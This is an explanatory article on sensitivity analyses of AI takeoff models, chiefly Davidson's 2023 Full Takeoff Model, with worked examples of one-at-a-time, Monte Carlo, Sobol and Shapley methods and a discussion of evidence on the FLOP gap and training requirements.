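# What makes simulated AI takeoff fast or slow: sensitivity analyses of takeoff models

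## What a takeoff model computes and how its inputs are tested

A takeoff model simulates how long artificial intelligence (AI) takes to get from one level of ability to a much higher one. This time is called the takeoff duration. The lower level is typically AI that can do a modest share of paid mental work, or of AI research in particular. The upper level is AI that can do all of that work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost any mental task.

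Forecasters and economists have built several of these models since 2023. A single model can give an answer of a few months or a few decades, depending on how much computation it takes to train highly capable AI, how quickly investment grows, and how much harder each further discovery becomes. Nobody knows these numbers well. Sensitivity analysis is the usual way to find out which of them matter most. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) adopts a definition in which the aim is to divide the uncertainty of a model's result among the uncertainties of its inputs.

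Changing one input can move takeoff duration and the arrival date of powerful AI in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster lowers the estimate of the computation needed for moderately capable AI but keeps the estimate for the most capable AI fixed. Moderately capable AI arrives earlier, and because it helps with research, the most capable AI arrives earlier too. But the interval between them, which is the takeoff duration, tends to grow.

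### Where takeoff starts and ends

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy introduced the Full Takeoff Model. In this model, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. "Automate" means AI can do the task and there is enough computation to run the copies needed to replace the people doing it. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but a 5% threshold might reflect one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

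The choice of tasks changes the measured takeoff duration even when the rest of the model stays the same. In one set of Davidson's runs, the median duration was 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. Research tasks may be easier to automate, which would start the measured period earlier, while AI is still doing little to speed up progress. Davidson also estimates the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, with a best guess of under a year. AGI here means AI that can perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

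Other models use capability levels that have no counterpart in Davidson's. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), takeoff starts with an Automated Coder, a system that can replace the whole coding staff of an AI project. It ends with a superintelligence whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. A three-year takeoff in this model therefore covers a different range of capabilities than a three-year takeoff in Davidson's.

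All of these measure what AI could do. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text of Davidson's study, separates them from measures of what AI does to the world, such as how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Takeoff in impact could be slower than takeoff in capability if regulation or caution kept capable systems out of use for years. It could also be faster, if more advanced systems faced shorter delays than weaker ones had.

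### The loop inside the model

Training an AI system takes a quantity of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two: it is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth of the operations that the algorithms of 2020 needed, one operation in 2025 counts as ten. The Open Philanthropy report breaks the effective compute of a training run into three factors:

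effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add.

Forecasters usually measure effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. The AGI training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AGI, measured relative to the algorithms of a fixed year. The FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20%. If training AGI takes 10^36 operations and training the 20% AI takes 10^32, the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four OOMs.

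At each time step, a takeoff model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses it to estimate the share of tasks that AI can do. It then adds the AI's work to the human research effort and calculates how much algorithms improve before the next step. Some models also calculate how chips and budgets change. The improved algorithms raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats. If this loop accelerates progress while the hardware stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

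How strongly the loop feeds itself depends on the equation for research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the version that several recent models borrow from growth economics:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most one, represents the parallelisation penalty, which arises because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only 41%. The exponent β represents how quickly ideas get harder to find.

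Once AI does all the research, the research workforce L equals computation multiplied by software efficiency A. L then grows with A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates, and each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the returns are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. Both are above one exactly when λ is larger than β.

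Research also needs several ingredients at once, such as researchers and the computation for their experiments. Most of the models combine them with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is computation, L is labour and a is a weight between zero and one. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches one and the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, in which extra computation always raises output, but by smaller and smaller amounts. When ρ is below zero, the scarce input limits output. With equal weights and unlimited computation, output can rise at most 1.4-fold at ρ = −2, fourfold at ρ =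 −0.5 and about a hundredfold at ρ = −0.15.

The ceiling may be too far off to matter over the period a model covers. The AI Futures Model uses a median ρ of about −0.15 for labour and computation. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR, uses the Cobb-Douglas form (ρ = 0) because the ratio between the two inputs changes only by a factor of 10 to 100 in the relevant years. This is a fairly good approximation if ρ is −0.15. With equal weights, a hundredfold rise in computation alone then multiplies output by 6.8, compared with 10 under Cobb-Douglas. The approximation is worse at ρ = −0.5, where the same rise multiplies output by only 3.3.

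### Testing the inputs

A model with two inputs can show how the tests differ. In this model, takeoff duration equals a gap, in OOMs of effective compute, divided by a speed, in OOMs per year. The gap ranges from 1 to 8 OOMs, the span that Davidson considers plausible, and the speed ranges from 0.25 to 1 OOM per year, a range chosen for illustration. Both inputs are log-uniform, meaning that equal ratios have equal probability, so a gap between 1 and 2 OOMs is as likely as one between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. The medians are 2.83 OOMs and 0.5 OOMs per year, which give a takeoff of 5.7 years.

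A one-at-a-time analysis moves one input from its low to its high value and leaves the others at their defaults. With the speed at 0.5, moving the gap from 1 to 8 OOMs lengthens takeoff from 2 years to 16. With the gap at 2.83, moving the speed from 1 down to 0.25 lengthens it from 2.8 years to 11.3, so the gap ranks first. This is still the most common kind of sensitivity analysis, according to *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*. It takes little compute and is easy to follow. Plotting the result across an input's whole range also shows curves and thresholds, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out.

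The weakness of this test is that its result depends on the default values of the other inputs. In the example, varying the speed changes the result by 8.5 years at a gap of 2.83 OOMs, but by 24 years at a gap of 8 and 3 years at a gap of 1. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report objected that results at the default values mislead if an input's effect is different elsewhere. The reviewer asked Davidson to average each input's effect over the possible values of all the others, and to do the same for pairs of inputs. Epoch AI, the research group that coded the Full Takeoff Model, describes the published test of the model's parameters as "superficial" in its announcement, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

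METR later did roughly what the reviewer had wanted, but for an arrival date instead of a takeoff duration. Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa fixed one parameter at a series of values, drew the rest at random from their distributions, and recorded the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research. The parameters that delayed that year the most were how quickly software improvements get harder and how slowly automation increases as AI gets better.

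Monte Carlo analysis draws every input at random, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. In the example, the median duration is 5.7 years and the middle 80% of runs fall between 2.1 and 15 years. One-at-a-time analysis cannot produce these figures because it never combines a large gap with a low speed and assigns no probabilities. However, the distribution alone does not show which input made it wide.

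An analyst can then correlate each input with duration across the runs. On logarithmic scales, the correlation is 0.83 for the gap and −0.55 for the speed. These correlations measure only association. If an analyst samples two inputs so that they are correlated, one of them can correlate strongly with duration even though the model barely responds to it. The reviewer of Davidson's report also asked for these correlations, but warned that they do not measure causes.

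The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's exact value. In the example, the logarithm of the duration is the logarithm of the gap minus the logarithm of the speed, so with independent inputs the variances add. The variance of a uniform distribution is proportional to the square of its width. Measured in doublings, the gap's range is 3 wide (from 1 to 8) and the speed's is 2 wide (from 0.25 to 1). The variances are therefore in the ratio 9 to 4, so the gap accounts for 9/13 of the total, or 69%, and the speed for 31%.

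These percentages are for the logarithm of the duration. For the duration in years, the gap alone accounts for 62% of the variance and the speed alone for 29%. Just under 10% comes from their interaction, because a low speed adds more years when the gap is large. Analysts often also report a total index, which counts an input's interactions along with its own effect. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains it as the share of the variance that would remain, on average, after one had learned the value of every other input. In the example, the total index is 71% for the gap and 38% for the speed, and the two overlap because both include the interaction.

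Interactions can be much larger in a real model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated Sobol indices for whether a software intelligence explosion occurs at all, using a model with six uncertain inputs and 200,000 random draws. Learning how fast AI becomes more efficient would remove 45% of the variance in that outcome, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs, so studying either alone could not resolve it. Because the outcome is yes or no, these shares don't directly measure what affects an explosion's duration.

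### Ranges and correlations

An input's measured importance depends on how strongly the model responds to it and how wide a range the author allows. Suppose new evidence narrows the gap in the example to between 2 and 4 OOMs, without changing the formula or the middle value. The gap's range is now one doubling wide, so its variance is a quarter of the speed's, and its share falls from 69% to 20%. The speed's share rises to 80%, even though the new evidence is only about the gap.

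Tadepalli's results are an example of this. In that model, an explosion requires AI to become efficient fast enough and to take over new research tasks fast enough. The efficiency condition compares the growth rate of efficiency with the growth rate of research input, and only their ratio counts, so a 10% increase in one offsets a 10% increase in the other. Growth of research input also enters the second condition, yet it accounts for only 11% of the variance, against 45% for efficiency progress. Most of the difference must come from the ranges, since the highest value for efficiency progress is nearly five times the lowest, while the highest for growth of research input is less than twice the lowest. The high share is therefore a good reason to measure efficiency progress better, but poor evidence that AI research responds more to efficiency than to staff.

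A wide range does not guarantee a large share either. Tadepalli varied the elasticity of substitution between research tasks from 0 to 0.83, but its share was 2%. This is because the elasticity affects only the condition about new tasks, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws.

The input ranges in takeoff models are often based on judgment. The AI Futures Model's developers say that data support only some of their parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) cites earlier work in which changing the assumed distributions was enough to reorder the inputs. A takeoff model's ranking of inputs therefore depends on the ranges its author chose, and a reader with firmer views about one input would probably get a different order.

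Correlation between inputs is a further complication. In Davidson's framework, if AGI is easier to train, the gap is smaller and the speed is higher, partly because companies can still quickly raise the share of the world's chips that they devote to the largest training run. To imitate this in the example, we can give the gap and the speed opposite ranks in half of the runs, so that the largest gap is paired with the lowest speed, and draw them independently in the other half. The correlation between their logarithms is then −0.5. Matching ranks would give +0.5 instead.

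| Gap range and correlation with speed | Variance removed by learning the gap | Variance removed by learning the speed | Middle 80% of durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 OOMs, independent | 69% | 31% | 2.1 to 15 years |
| 2 to 4 OOMs, independent | 20% | 80% | 3.1 to 10 years |
| 1 to 8 OOMs, correlation −0.5 | 84% | 64% | 1.7 to 19 years |
| 1 to 8 OOMs, correlation +0.5 | 57% | 4% | 2.9 to 11 years |

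(The variance is that of the logarithm of duration; the speed runs from 0.25 to 1 OOM a year throughout.)

With the negative correlation, the distribution widens at both ends and the two shares add up to 148%. Knowing the gap now also gives information about the speed, so some variance is counted twice. With the positive correlation, a large gap tends to come with a high speed, and the two partly cancel. The shares then add up to 61%, although the logarithmic formula contains no interaction. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that when inputs depend on each other, a Sobol index is no longer the percentage of variance that an input explains. It describes an alternative from game theory, the Shapley effect, which averages an input's contribution over all the groups of other inputs it could join. Shapley effects always add up to 100%. For the correlation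 of −0.5, they are 60% for the gap and 40% for the speed.

### Equations and chance

All of these tests vary the numbers in a model but not its equations, so they can miss growth paths like one Ord describes. In the standard equation, the rate of progress is proportional to some power of A, and any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If the rate is instead proportional to A · log(A), growth is still faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. No exponent in the standard equation produces this path.

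Changes to a model's structure have shifted forecasts in practice. When the AI Futures Model replaced its developers' earlier model in 2025, their median date for full automation of coding became roughly three to five years later. They say this was mainly because the new model better represents how AI speeds up research before full automation, and that such improvements changed their views more than new data did. Davidson's reviewer was blunter about the risk of getting the structure wrong, comparing the whole exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without any knowledge of electricity.

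Takeoff duration can also vary by chance, even when every input is known exactly. Most takeoff models return a single duration for a given set of inputs, so a Monte Carlo analysis that draws only the inputs at random misses this variation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. With one illustrative set of inputs, the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, the paper's formulas give a mean of 17 months with a standard deviation of 2.3 months. If each improvement doubles capability, the mean is 19 months and the standard deviation is 7 months.

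## The Full Takeoff Model of 2023, from inputs to years

With best-guess inputs, the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) gives a takeoff of about 5 years, measured from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) first counts only rising human investment, which gives 8 years in a simple calculation and 12 in the full model. Adding the work that AI itself does shortens the full model's estimate from 12 years to 5.

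### One time step

At each time step, the model first calculates the effective compute of the largest training run (software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent), which determines the tasks that AI can do. In the default scenario, assuming 2020 algorithms, 10^32 FLOP is enough to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10^36 is enough for all of them. The model sets the requirements for the percentages in between using a rule that Davidson describes as "pretty hacky". If the tasks were spread evenly across these four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effective compute would let AI do another 20% of tasks.

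The need for enough computation to replace everyone who does a task rarely delays automation. According to the report for Open Philanthropy, the best-guess inputs imply that the world could run about 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time anyone trained the first one.

The next stage is production. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines machines, human labour and AI labour in the CES form, except that software research uses computation for experiments in place of machines. The outputs then set the starting point for the next time step. Software research makes algorithms more efficient, hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, and a larger economy spends more on chips. The extra effective compute is used to train AI that can do more tasks and to run more copies of AI on the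 tasks it can already do.

A simplified version without bottlenecks shows when this feedback starts to matter. Yearly research input is then

I = L^(1−f) · C^f

where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute running AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. The growth rate of I is the average of the growth rates of L and C, weighted by 1 − f and f. Suppose human research grows by 25% a year and effective compute by 100%. (These are continuous rates, which is why they add; 100% a year means multiplying by about 2.7.) When AI does 20% of research tasks, research input grows by 40% a year. When AI does 60%, it grows by 70%.

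*Takeoff speeds report* uses this version to estimate when AI starts to contribute more growth than human investment alone would. This happens when AI does about 25% of the tasks for software and hardware research, and about 45% for spending on chips. The fraction for chip spending is higher partly because the model assigns half of the world's production to machines that AI cannot replace. Bottlenecks would raise both percentages somewhat. The measured takeoff therefore begins shortly before AI becomes the main source of growth in research.

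Davidson chose the schedule for human investment himself and did not calculate what would be profitable for firms. When AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, companies and governments "wake up" to its economic and strategic value, and spending on chips and research starts to grow faster. This happens before takeoff, which begins at 20%.

The multiplication at the start of each time step treats better algorithms as a fixed multiplier, worth the same on small and large training runs, which is open to dispute. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites measurements showing that the transformer, the neural network design most language models use, gained a larger advantage over the older LSTM design as runs grew. If that pattern continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, switching from LSTMs to transformers would save about 150 times more computation at the larger size than at the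 smaller one. The FTM would then understate software progress on very large runs, and its takeoffs would be too slow. But this evidence covers only one change of design, and the extrapolation spans 12 OOMs.

### The default inputs

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
| FLOP gap (from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks) | 4 OOMs |
| Doublings of hardware efficiency per doubling of cumulative research spending | about 5 |
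| Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research spending | 1.25 |
| Yearly growth of hardware research spending, before and after wake-up | 4%, then 17% |
| Yearly growth of software research spending, before and after wake-up | 20%, then 25% |
| Yearly growth of world spending on AI chips after wake-up | 22% |
| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.5 |

The training requirement comes from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors framework, which uses comparisons with brains and evolution, along with trends in machine learning. Cotra's median was 10^35 FLOP for AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Davidson added one order of magnitude because AI that can do every cognitive task is probably harder to train.

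To estimate the returns to hardware research, Davidson divided the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. For graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, FLOP per dollar grew 28% a year and cumulative spending grew 5.4%, so each doubling of spending gave 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. The estimate depends on the period, and data on computing hardware in general give 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 but 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. The model also lowers the returns as chips approach physical limits.

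The software figure rests on weaker data. The computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, so efficiency grew by 52% a year. Research input in computer vision grew by about 20% a year, judging by the number of people publishing papers. Together, these rates imply about 2.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research input. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who argued that researchers get quick feedback on an established image test and would progress more slowly towards something nobody has built. Keeping 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years and make takeoff faster. The choice is hard to check because nobody can yet measure how quickly the training requirement for AGI is falling.

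The investment figures are no more certain. *Takeoff speeds report* calls them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". It bases the 22% growth in chip spending on chip manufacturers' revenue growth, the time it takes to build a factory, and the growth of munitions production in the Second World War. For hardware research, its comparisons include American defence and space research after that war.

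### Evidence on the size of the FLOP gap

The gap has no historical growth rate to extrapolate, so Davidson combined several kinds of indirect evidence into a best guess of 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

The distance between existing AI and AGI sets an upper limit on the gap. In mid-2022, the largest publicly known training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap is at most 11.5 OOMs. Davidson judged that a run of 10^27 FLOP, about 300 times larger than the 2022 run, would not produce AI that could readily do 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to 9 OOMs. A rougher extrapolation from the growth of AI's economic value puts the 20% level above 3 × 10^28 FLOP, which would lower the limit to 7.5 OOMs.

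Two estimates based on language models suggest a gap of around 5 OOMs. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. The second estimate starts from Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of future GPT models' scores on a set of benchmarks, in which the first benchmark to pass 90% did so 4 to 5 OOMs before the last. *Takeoff speeds report* reduces this to about 3 OOMs, partly because later models use computation more efficiently. It then adds 2 because benchmark designers choose tests that are about the right difficulty for current models, while paid work varies much more in difficulty.

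Some kinds of training also take far more computation than others. AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-1, a language model of similar size. If language models can automate some jobs but others need training like AlphaStar's, the gap could exceed 4 OOMs for that reason alone. Training also takes more computation when AI must work longer on each example before anyone can tell whether it did well. If ten seconds is enough for 20% of tasks but the hardest tasks take a month, the gap is over 5 OOMs. Davidson gave this last argument little weight because researchers disagree about whether this length of time is a useful concept.

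Evidence from brains points to a much smaller gap. Studies of brain volume and IQ suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. At that rate, a brain ten times larger would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson thought this range would span the gap between performing under 20% of tasks and performing nearly all of them. Training computation rises with roughly the square of a model's size, so a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much, a gap of 2 OOMs. Comparing chimpanzees with humans gives a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs. In the board game Go, going from the level of an intermediate amateur to that of the world's best player took 1 to 3 OOMs of extra training.

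The gap may also be small because it is awkward to automate only part of a job. Suppose every job consists of 90 tasks drawn from the same pool of 100, and a company can use AI in a job only once AI can do 80 of the 90. AI might then learn to do most of the 100 tasks without automating any part of a job, and soon afterwards automate nearly all jobs at once. This matters for the FTM's measure of takeoff, because "readily" requires that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

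Davidson's best guess for the gap came partly from a weighted average of the different kinds of evidence. The reviewer objected that several of the estimates are lower bounds. Evidence from within a single skill misses most of the variation, because AI surpassed people at some tasks long before it could do others at all. For example, AI covered the whole human range in Go while most paid work remained out of reach. IQ comparisons have a similar weakness, because the people who find a task easy or hard may not be a good guide to what AI finds easy or hard. Averaging a lower bound of 2 with one of 5 gives 3.5, which contradicts the second bound. The reviewer would roughly take the largest bound instead, and concluded that the FTM may underestimate the gap.

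The objection is right about the bounds, and *Takeoff speeds report* itself calls the evidence from brains and from single skills low-end estimates. But the reviewer defined the gap as the distance from the easiest economically useful task to the hardest. The FTM starts at 20% of tasks, so some of that distance lies before its takeoff begins. The difficulty of partial automation also reduces the gap, and it isn't a lower bound. A best guess of 5 or 6 OOMs would be reasonable given the objection, but 8 would need more evidence than the reviewer offered.

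The gap also depends on the training requirement. If training AGI took only 10^30 FLOP, Davidson's best guess for the gap would fall to 2 or 3 OOMs, because the requirement would be closer to the compute used to train existing AI. At 10^38 FLOP or more, his best guess would rise to 5 or 6 OOMs, because some tasks would probably need very long and expensive training.

### Crossing the gap with human investment alone

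The first estimate of takeoff duration leaves out any help from AI. After wake-up, effective compute in the largest run initially grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Almost half of this growth comes from giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's chips. Once that share reaches a practical maximum, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year.

In the default calculation, the rising share contributes one OOM. The other sources of growth (better algorithms, better chips and more chips) must supply the remaining three, which takes 7.5 years at 0.4 OOMs a year. Davidson rounds this to 8. The rising share adds no time because it happens alongside the other improvements.

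The share's contribution matters most when the gap is small. If the gap is 2 OOMs, the share again supplies one, and the other sources supply the second in 2.5 years. Halving the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 therefore cuts the duration by two thirds. Each further OOM adds 2.5 years, so a gap of 6 OOMs would take 12.5 years and a gap of 8 would take 17.5.

The share had a lot of room to grow when Davidson made these estimates. In 2022, the world's stand-alone graphics processors could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, or ten times that if the slower processors in phones and other devices are included. *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that one training run could realistically use about 10% of the total, for example by occupying 30% of the chips for four months. Such a run would have used 1,000 to 10,000 times (3 to 4 OOMs) more computation than the largest run at the time. Davidson expected spending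 on the largest run to grow 400-fold by 2030 and spending on the world's chips to grow fivefold. The share would then be 80 times larger, leaving only 1 to 2 OOMs of room.

It is uncertain how quickly a company could use this room. Davidson says the share would triple each year but also gives a continuous growth rate of 72%, which would only about double it each year. The 8-year estimate hardly depends on which is right, because the share adds its one OOM in about two years at the higher rate and three at the lower, while the other three OOMs take 7.5 years either way.

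With a small gap and plenty of room, the rate matters much more. Davidson thought a company could conceivably raise the share a hundredfold in one year, perhaps by buying most of the output of the chip designer Nvidia or the manufacturer TSMC. That alone would cross a gap of 2 OOMs in a year, and the other improvements would shorten the crossing to about ten months. This implies that larger training runs before takeoff would make the takeoff slower, because they would use up the room in advance. Davidson did not recommend this, since larger runs might also bring on the wake-up sooner and leave less time to prepare.

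The full model's treatment of human investment lengthens the default takeoff from 8 years to about 12. It includes the parallelisation penalty, which limits what a sudden increase in researchers can achieve. It also separates the stock of chips from the number made each year, which delays the effect of higher production and better designs.

### What partial automation adds

Takeoff would last twelve years if companies trained increasingly capable AI but used it only for demonstrations. To add AI's contribution, the FTM needs a way to calculate how much more gets done when AI can do some tasks but not others.

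Suppose AI automates a share x of equally important tasks. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work as before. If AI matches this amount of work on each task it has taken over, total output rises by the same factor. For example, automating half the tasks doubles output.

AI can do much more than match people, since copies of it are cheap to run. But when ρ is below zero, extra work on the automated tasks helps less and less, because people still have to do the others. In the CES function, each task contributes its output raised to the power ρ. With unlimited AI, the contribution of the automated tasks to this sum goes to zero, leaving

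Y = [(1 − x) · (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where output before automation equals one. Automation therefore raises output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). Davidson's default of ρ = −0.5 makes the exponent 3. With half the tasks automated, the increase is then between 2-fold and 8-fold.

| Share of tasks automated | Increase if AI only matches people | Limit with unlimited AI, ρ = −0.5 | Limit with unlimited AI, ρ = −2 |
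|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.95× | 1.4× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× | 2.8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× | 8× |

At the start of takeoff, with 20% of tasks automated, ρ makes little difference. At 75%, changing ρ from −0.5 to −2 lowers the limit from 64-fold to 8-fold. Where the result falls between the two limits depends on how many copies of AI are at work. Davidson expects this number to be large in research, because the share of the world's computation devoted to AI software researchers rises quickly after wake-up, up to about 20%.

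The formula applies to research as well as to goods and services, but it gives only the immediate effect. An eightfold increase in research work does not keep progress eight times faster for long, because researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner. This slowdown matters more when the gap is wide, because a wide gap takes longer to cross.

The formula also lets output rise without limit as AI takes over the last tasks. To prevent this, the FTM assigns a fixed share of tasks to machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Building a house, for example, takes materials and tools as well as planning. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise world output about 6-fold and hardware research about 100-fold. In the FTM, AI can therefore speed up research far more than it speeds up the rest of the economy.

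In the simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, from 12 years to 5. The report for Open Philanthropy reproduces this factor with a short calculation. Let x now represent the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do, which falls from 0.8 to 0 during takeoff. Without automation, x falls at a constant speed of 1, so takeoff takes 0.8 units of time. With automation, the speed is 1/x, the factor by which output rises if AI only matches people. Takeoff then takes the integral of x from 0 to 0.8, which is 0.8²/2 = 0.32. Dividing 0.8 by 0.32 gives 2.5.

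The close match is partly a coincidence. The calculation ignores the extra output from running many more copies of AI, which would speed up the crossing. At the upper limit for ρ = −0.5, the speed would be 1/x³ and automation would shorten takeoff by a factor of 7.8. The calculation also ignores the growing difficulty of research and the limits set by equipment and experiments, which slow the crossing. These omissions roughly cancel in the default scenario, but they may not with other inputs.

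By the same calculation, progress over the five years could be uneven. Going from 20% of tasks to 60% takes 3.75 years, and going from 60% to 100% takes the remaining 1.25.

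## Which inputs moved the 2023 results most

In the 2023 test of the Full Takeoff Model, the AGI training requirement changed takeoff duration more than any other input, and the FLOP gap came second. Davidson moved one input at a time from a "conservative" value to an "aggressive" one and held the others at their best guesses. Aggressive here means faster takeoff, which is not always the same as earlier AGI. These seven inputs mattered most, in order:

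| Rank | Input | What shortens takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI training requirement | A lower requirement |
| 2 | FLOP gap | A narrower gap |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty | A weaker penalty |
| 4 | Returns to software research | Higher returns |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than the wider economy | A bigger difference |
| 6 | Bottleneck from tasks that AI cannot yet do | A weaker bottleneck (ρ closer to zero) |
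| 7 | Trade of training compute for running time | A larger possible trade |

Davidson's summary gives this order but not how many years each input adds or removes. The calculation with human investment alone, in which the default takeoff lasts 7.5 years, gives a rough idea of the size of these effects. It leaves out AI's own help with research, so its durations are only useful for comparing inputs.

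### The training requirement

The training requirement affects both the distance that AI has to cover during takeoff and the speed at which it does so.

The compute required to train AGI affects the distance because it caps the FLOP gap, at 5.5 orders of magnitude if AGI takes 10^30 FLOP. It also affects the speed because it determines what share of the world's computation the largest training run already uses when takeoff begins. If the requirement is low, that share is still small and a company can raise it quickly, but if the requirement is high, the share may already have reached its practical maximum.

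The midpoints of Davidson's best guesses for the gap are 2.5 OOMs at a requirement of 10^30 FLOP and 5.5 at 10^38. With these gaps, if the largest run's rising share of chips supplies one OOM in both cases, takeoff lasts 3.8 years with the low requirement and 11.3 with the high one. If the share instead has plenty of room to grow with the low requirement and none with the high one, takeoff lasts 3.6 and 13.8 years. Most of the difference therefore comes from the gap. Losing the room to grow adds 2.5 years with the high requirement, but extra room shortens takeoff by only 0.2 years with the low one, because raising the share takes time.

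This makes the requirement's first-place ranking harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the published code, describes a test in which every other input stays at its best guess. In that test, the gap would stay at 4 OOMs whatever the requirement, and the cap would have no effect, so the requirement could change the duration only by changing when takeoff happens. A later takeoff leaves less room to raise the share of chips, and it brings chips closer to their physical limits and spending on hardware research closer to the model's ceiling of 1% of world output. Either these timing effects are large, or the requirement ranked first because its range was so wide. Davidson's own comparison scenarios run from 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP.

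Davidson also reran the Monte Carlo analysis with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date at which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2034. These results give a better idea of the requirement's full effect, including its effect on the gap, because the sampling gives lower requirements smaller gaps on average.

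### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

A wider gap between the requirements for AI that can do 20% of tasks and for AGI lengthens takeoff. If the AGI requirement stays fixed, a wider gap also brings AGI sooner, because the less capable AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up research.

A short calculation separates the two effects. Let D be the distance from existing AI to AGI in OOMs, G the gap, s the speed of progress before takeoff, and k the factor by which AI's help raises the average speed during takeoff. Then

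takeoff duration = G / (k · s)

time until AGI = (D − G) / s + G / (k · s)

Davidson's simulations suggest that k is about 2.5. With D = 10 and s = 0.5 OOMs a year, both chosen for illustration, the results are:

| FLOP gap | Years before takeoff | Takeoff duration | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 16 | 1.6 years | 17.6 |
| 4 OOMs | 12 | 3.2 years | 15.2 |
| 6 OOMs | 8 | 4.8 years | 12.8 |

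Each extra order of magnitude of gap lengthens takeoff by 0.8 years and makes AGI arrive 1.2 years earlier. AGI arrives earlier only because AI speeds up more of the progress towards it. If AI gave no help (k = 1), AGI would take 20 years whatever the gap.

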